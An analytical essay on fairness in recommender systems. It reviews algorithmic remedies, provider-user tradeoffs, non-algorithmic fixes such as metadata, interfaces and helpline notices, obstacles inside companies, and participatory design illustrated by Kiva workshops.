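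Other results are more favourable to algorithms. Rastegarpanah and colleagues added invented users to the training data, with ratings chosen to make the predictions fairer to real people. When Boratto and colleagues tried this on Last.FM, the typical error in predicted ratings fell from 1.490 to 1.189 on a five-point scale, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.145 to 0.029, so both groups must have gained. However, the original model was unusually poor, and the sample had only 268 people. On MovieLens, the same method did not change the gender gap.

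Some remedies had side effects. One by Burke and colleagues turned an advantage for women on Last.FM into a slightly larger advantage for men. Kamishima and colleagues designed a method for recommendation independence rather than equal accuracy. On MovieLens, two of its three versions made predicted ratings clearly more independent of gender but widened the accuracy gap between women and men by more than half.

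Boratto and colleagues could not say which remedy was best for a given situation. The two methods they later tried on a wider range of recommenders, Li's re-ranking and the 2018 resampling, did not transfer well. All of these tests used old records, so they do not show whether real users would have noticed a difference. A team that wants to use one of these methods has to test it on its own system, and it should not count a smaller gap as success until it has checked that the worse-served group gained.

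### Fairness to providers

Consumers' interests can also conflict when a system has to be fair to the people whose items it recommends. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) asked which users get worse recommendations as a result.

In their mathematical model, the system recommends one item to each user. If it doesn't have to be fair to providers, it can give everyone their favourite, and no user's result affects anyone else's. Once every item must receive a fair amount of benefit, some users have to be shown the unpopular ones, and the system can no longer choose for each user separately.

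Treating providers well makes recommendations only slightly worse for users if tastes vary. Suppose half the users love the first of two items and the other half love the second. Showing everyone their favourite then treats both providers well too. If all the users prefer the first item, the system has to show some of them the second to treat its provider well.

New users are at particular risk. The system has no data on their tastes, so it treats them as average. An average user appears to have no strong preferences, so showing that user an item few others want seems to sacrifice the least utility. Greenwood and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a new user can lose almost all utility this way, even when the system is designed to protect whoever is worst off. Without the duty to providers, the loss from not knowing the user's tastes need not exceed half.

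They then built a trial recommender for computer science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. Each run used 500 authors as readers and 200 papers to recommend, and one experiment treated a tenth of the readers as new. The system could guarantee the worst-off paper up to about 90% of the best achievable level with little harm to readers, but beyond that the harm rose steeply. New readers did badly, as the theory predicted, but on average they did about as badly with no fairness rule for the papers' authors. The lack of information about their tastes hurt these readers more than the fairness rule did, so learning what they like would probably help them more than relaxing the rule.

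## What can be changed besides the algorithm, and who should decide?

New readers could name a few favourite papers when they sign up, which would give a recommender information about their tastes without any change to its ranking algorithm. Ekstrand and colleagues collect remedies of this kind in their third map, alongside algorithmic ones such as re-ranking and adding a fairness term in training.

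### The third map

A team can change the data a system learns from. For instance, removing spam reviews stops fake praise from influencing what a shop recommends. A company can also set aside money to collect data about people it serves badly. But work on data can have side effects. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits what a model reveals about any one person, can make existing biases in the data worse.

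Pinterest, a site for collecting and searching images, changed its interface so that someone who searches for "summer hairstyles" can narrow the results to one of six hair patterns, such as coily or curly. Because users choose the pattern themselves, Pinterest doesn't have to infer it from their past behaviour. The feature still depends on an algorithm, because Pinterest had to detect the hair pattern in more than 500 million images. Ekstrand and colleagues quote the company's description of the feature but give no measurement of whether it helped anyone.

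Another interface, designed by Yashar Deldjoo and colleagues, lets a child hold up a toy truck to get television programmes about trucks, so a child who can't spell could use it. But interfaces that adapt to their users may have to collect or infer more about them, including whether they are children.

Teams tend to fix what they measure, so evaluation and engineering priorities should be set together. A search company could add children's failed queries to the tests it runs before every release, so that engineers would notice if an update undid an earlier improvement. Ekstrand and colleagues also recommend mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap between groups is due to a particular intermediate cause. Managers can use that estimate to decide which repair to fund.

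Ekstrand and his co-authors rely on the 2020 study by Rakova, Cramer and colleagues for changes to the organisation. Companies that take responsibility for the effects of their AI systems try to anticipate problems instead of reacting to them, set up internal structures to handle concerns, agree on what counts as success, and resolve tensions between teams. For example, a company might require a review of likely harms before launch and give someone the authority to delay the launch.

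Finally, a company can offer a new product. Spotify and Netflix have made services for children, and start-ups such as BiblioNasium have built reading sites for them. New products may also push existing firms to do better. Ekstrand and colleagues concede that a new product often does not fix the old one. A child who types "Sven movie" into an ordinary search engine still gets the same results, however good the children's version is.

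### A music service with poor metadata

In their 2022 position paper, Ekstrand and Pera briefly describe a music service that works badly for listeners in one region because it has poor metadata, the information attached to a song, such as its artist, language and genre. They suggest that investing in this data could make the service more equally useful. They don't compare the investment with other remedies, but the five contextual factors from the 2024 paper could be used to do so.

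Suppose a listener would enjoy 100 songs from the region, but 60 of them have the wrong genre or a misspelled artist, so the candidate generator never picks them. Re-ranking can improve the order of the other 40 but can't recover the missing 60. A fairness term in training would penalise the gap between regions, but it wouldn't give the model any information about what the mislabelled songs sound like, and it could narrow the gap by making results worse for the better-served regions.

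The table applies the five factors to this case. The entries are illustrations and would differ from company to company.

| Factor | Re-ranking | Fairness term | Better metadata | Local experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Uses listeners' location | Uses listeners' location | Needs no data on listeners | Local employment law applies |
| Costs | Low | Retraining and testing | Grow with the catalogue | Salaries |
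| Business arrangements | Few obstacles | Few obstacles | Record labels may control the data | Can negotiate with local labels |
| Staff and infrastructure | Existing engineers | Existing engineers | A data team | New hires, unless editors already work there |
| Type of impact | Usefulness | Usefulness | Usefulness and representation | Usefulness and representation |

If the region has 200,000 songs and correcting the metadata for each takes three minutes, the work would take one person 10,000 hours, or more than five years. Correcting only 10,000 songs would take about three months. Play counts are a poor way to choose those songs, because people rarely play songs that the service never shows them. Someone who knows the region's music could choose better, which is a good reason to hire local experts before buying a large amount of data.

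What needs to change also depends on the type of impact. If a music service files several distinct local styles under "world music", it misrepresents them even to listeners who find every song they want, and changing the ranking would not correct the label.

This assumes that the metadata is the cause. A team could check by correcting the metadata for a random half of a sample of songs and seeing whether more listeners found and kept those songs than the uncorrected ones. If they didn't, the money would be better spent elsewhere. A company that already has editors making playlists in the region could run this test within weeks.

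### Do the other remedies work?

Few of the non-algorithmic remedies in the map come with evidence of their effect. Helpline notices are among the few such design remedies that researchers have tested. Since 2010, search engines have gradually begun to show a suicide helpline at the top of the page for suicide-related searches.

Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed none in Hong Kong or Taiwan. If the notices changed how people searched, users of the two engines should have behaved differently in those two places. In Taiwan, 75.5% of Google users went on to make further suicide-related searches, compared with 80.1% of Bing users. In Hong Kong, the figures were 75.0% for Google and 69.6% for Bing. Neither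 difference was statistically significant.

On Bing, 38.6% of people who clicked on a notice later searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click. This difference was also not significant.

This is weak evidence that the notices do nothing. The Hong Kong percentages are consistent with as few as 23 Bing users and 28 Google users, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also could not isolate the effect of displaying a notice in their model of clicks on Bing, apparently because Bing's practice varied by region, and the standard error of that estimate was more than three times the estimate itself. The notices are meant to get people to phone a helpline, but search logs don't record when someone reads the number and calls it.

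People who saw a larger share of pages discouraging suicide were more likely to search for prevention resources within the next week (a hazard ratio of 1.18, where 1 would mean no association). Cheng and Yom-Tov therefore recommend keeping the notices but putting more effort into ranking prevention pages. The better-supported remedy for this harm is partly algorithmic, though the study was observational and cannot show that the pages caused the searches.

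A later randomised trial, *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, tested advertisements on the results page, probably below a hotline banner. Many people engaged with them, and in one of its studies many called the national hotline from the page the advertisement opened. The trial measured engagement, so it does not show whether fewer people attempted suicide. But a call is much closer to the goal of preventing suicide than a change in someone's searches, and the result suggests that a banner alone misses many people.

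### What gets in the way inside companies

The evidence on what obstructs fairness work is better than the evidence on how to remove the obstacles. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews conducted in 2022 with 11 practitioners who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, while more than half of their time went to building and testing models.

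Every company had a fairness team, but it usually joined a project only after the model had gone live, when its advice could be out of date. Most practitioners could decide for themselves whether to follow that advice. They would normally remove a single feature from a model if the fairness team asked, but a request that meant a lot of work led to a longer discussion. Keeping the system running was more urgent than fairness.

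Practitioners spoke much more warmly of their legal teams, who joined early and gave clear answers. One practitioner said that when the lawyers said no, "then it is a clear 'no'". Fairness advice was harder to act on, partly because it used unfamiliar vocabulary and partly because they had no standard procedure for trading off the interests of different groups, of which some practitioners had thousands to consider.

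Practitioners typically made more than five new fairness metrics for each project, and poor documentation made old ones hard to reuse. Some distrusted published methods for reducing unfairness because a large drop in a live system's performance would be "a disaster".

These accounts support the claim that organisations are a place to intervene. Bringing the fairness team in earlier would take few resources, and practitioners said they wanted it. But Yan and colleagues did not compare companies that had done this with companies that hadn't. They also interviewed only technical staff, and a fairness team might have told them that engineers ignored good advice.

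### A list without a ranking

The third map's main weakness, as its authors acknowledge, is that it has no tested rule for choosing a remedy. The five factors helped with the music service largely because the cause was already known. The factors are unweighted and can favor different remedies. Re-ranking is cheap and suits the existing staff, while better metadata suits the harm, so two sensible managers could use the same list and reach opposite decisions.

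Much of what companies have learned about remedies never appears in journals, and Ekstrand and colleagues want academics to take account of it. Academics have so far had little incentive to compare different kinds of remedy. They can compare two ranking algorithms on an existing data set in an afternoon, but to compare an algorithm with a new interface or a hiring decision, they need real users and a company's cooperation. In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) examined the 65 papers on recommender systems presented between 2022 and 2024 at SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference, and found that none was based on a user study.

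### Sharing the decision

Without a tested rule for choosing, much depends on who chooses. The 2024 paper ends with questions about who takes part, how they turn impacts into objectives, and how they decide which impacts come first. Its other questions are about who gets to imagine the possibilities and who only lives with the consequences.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users, providers and other affected people should share power over a system's goals, design and evaluation. At present, designers usually come up with an idea, test it on old data and then try it on users, whose clicks help decide whether it stays. Users can reject what designers offer, but they seldom get to propose alternatives or question what the test measures.

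The alternative comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way for workers and their unions to influence the technology in their workplaces. Ekstrand and colleagues use a four-level scale of participation. The examples in the last column apply it to the music service.

| Level | What the people affected can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions when designers ask | Listeners answer a survey about missing songs |
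| Involvement | Contribute more substantially to decisions | Listeners and artists help to revise the genre labels |
| Participation | Guide the design and even set its agenda | They put metadata ahead of a new ranking model |
| Co-production | Have an equal say over goals and outcomes | They share the decision on whether a new version is good enough to launch |

Many self-described participatory AI projects hold a single workshop to get reactions to something the designers have already made. Ekstrand and colleagues rank this no higher than involvement. They want designers to keep contributing technical knowledge but give up the final decision. They also want the discussion to start before anyone has decided that a recommender system is the answer, so that the non-algorithmic remedies in the third map can still be considered.

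None of their own cases amounts to co-production. One involves Kiva, a non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Researchers interviewed Kiva employees and found that their ideas of fairness varied with the people they worked with, such as lenders, borrowers or partner organisations. An earlier study had asked users for their views. System designers still had to turn what people said into formulas, and could miss something the speaker thought too obvious to mention.

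The other case concerns teachers looking for non-fiction that their pupils can read. In interviews, teachers said that Google often failed to find suitable texts or led them to paywalled pages. They were interested in a system that would match pupils' interests, filter by reading level and find free material that suited the curriculum. The interviews were closer to consultation, and Ekstrand and colleagues argue that teachers should also help set the machine-learning model's objectives and the metrics used to judge it.

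### Kiva's workshops

Robin Burke, a co-author of the 2022 monograph and of *Recommending With, Not For*, has since helped extend the Kiva work. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The employees discussed which loans Kiva should show a new lender and which it should recommend by email to an existing one.

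One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which borrowers deserved help. They also discussed photographs, because a clear picture of a smiling face may attract money for reasons unrelated to need.

The researchers drew up a set of possible indicators from these discussions, including which kinds of photograph go with successful funding, how many lenders search on their own instead of relying on recommendations, and how funding rates differ between regions. They plan to build a dashboard so that employees can follow the indicators and argue about them. Each workshop group agreed on three key indicators, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

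No lenders or borrowers took part. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from getting lenders' details, and that involving borrowers in dozens of countries raised practical, linguistic and ethical problems. These are good reasons, but the omission affects the result. Some employees argued that winning repeat lenders ultimately benefits borrowers, because Kiva can then fund more loans. That may be true of borrowers in general, but someone whose own loan never reached the top of the page might disagree.

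### Obstacles to sharing power

Even a willing organisation like Kiva struggled to involve the people furthest from its offices. Ekstrand and colleagues expect the problem of scale to be worse for global platforms, since no workshop can represent a billion users. They suggest starting with small systems for well-defined needs and combining what people learn from them. It is unclear how well this would work for a platform that has to apply one policy across many communities.

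The participants may also want incompatible things. Artists might want listeners to hear their new songs, while listeners prefer the old hits. Ekstrand and colleagues mention ranking goals in a hierarchy, as long as the participants draw it up themselves, but they would then disagree about the hierarchy. *Who Controls the Curriculum for AI?* (2026) describes recent calls for participatory design of educational AI as part of a long history of disputes over local control of the curriculum. Teachers, parents and officials who disagree about what children should read are unlikely to agree on what a system should recommend to them.

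Fairness is also hard to evaluate. Anybody can see that a list is missing a favourite film, but it takes statistics to tell whether a system treats thousands of artists fairly, and even experienced designers can misread them. Ekstrand and colleagues call for metrics and reports that non-experts can use. Lay people may also notice things that metrics miss. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary users should help to audit search results, because expert evaluations overlook how users experience harm and trust.

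Profit is probably the hardest obstacle. A platform that earns money from attention has little reason to let users vote against a feature that holds their attention, and Ekstrand and colleagues offer no way to make it do so. Kiva is an unusually favourable case because its mission is to widen access to credit. In 2026 Ekstrand addressed corporate power more directly by co-organising a workshop at SIGIR. Mitra, Mckay and colleagues describe its subject in *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)* as resisting "corporate and authoritarian capture" of information platforms. The organisers hoped to work on a manifesto with the participants.

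To make recommender systems more useful to society, Jannach and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on small gains in accuracy for films and shopping, and more on problems such as health, education and saving energy. They distinguish pursuing a social benefit, such as setting out to reduce polarisation on a social network, from avoiding harm, such as limiting hateful posts because they damage the network's reputation.

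Both groups want experts from other fields to take part and real people to test the results. But Jannach and colleagues mainly ask researchers to choose better problems, and a researcher could follow their advice without giving anyone else a say. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that a well-meaning system can impose its designers' idea of what is good. For example, an app that steers people towards healthier recipes would fit Jannach and colleagues' programme. Ekstrand and colleagues would also want the people who cook and eat the meals to help decide what "healthier" means and whether the app works.
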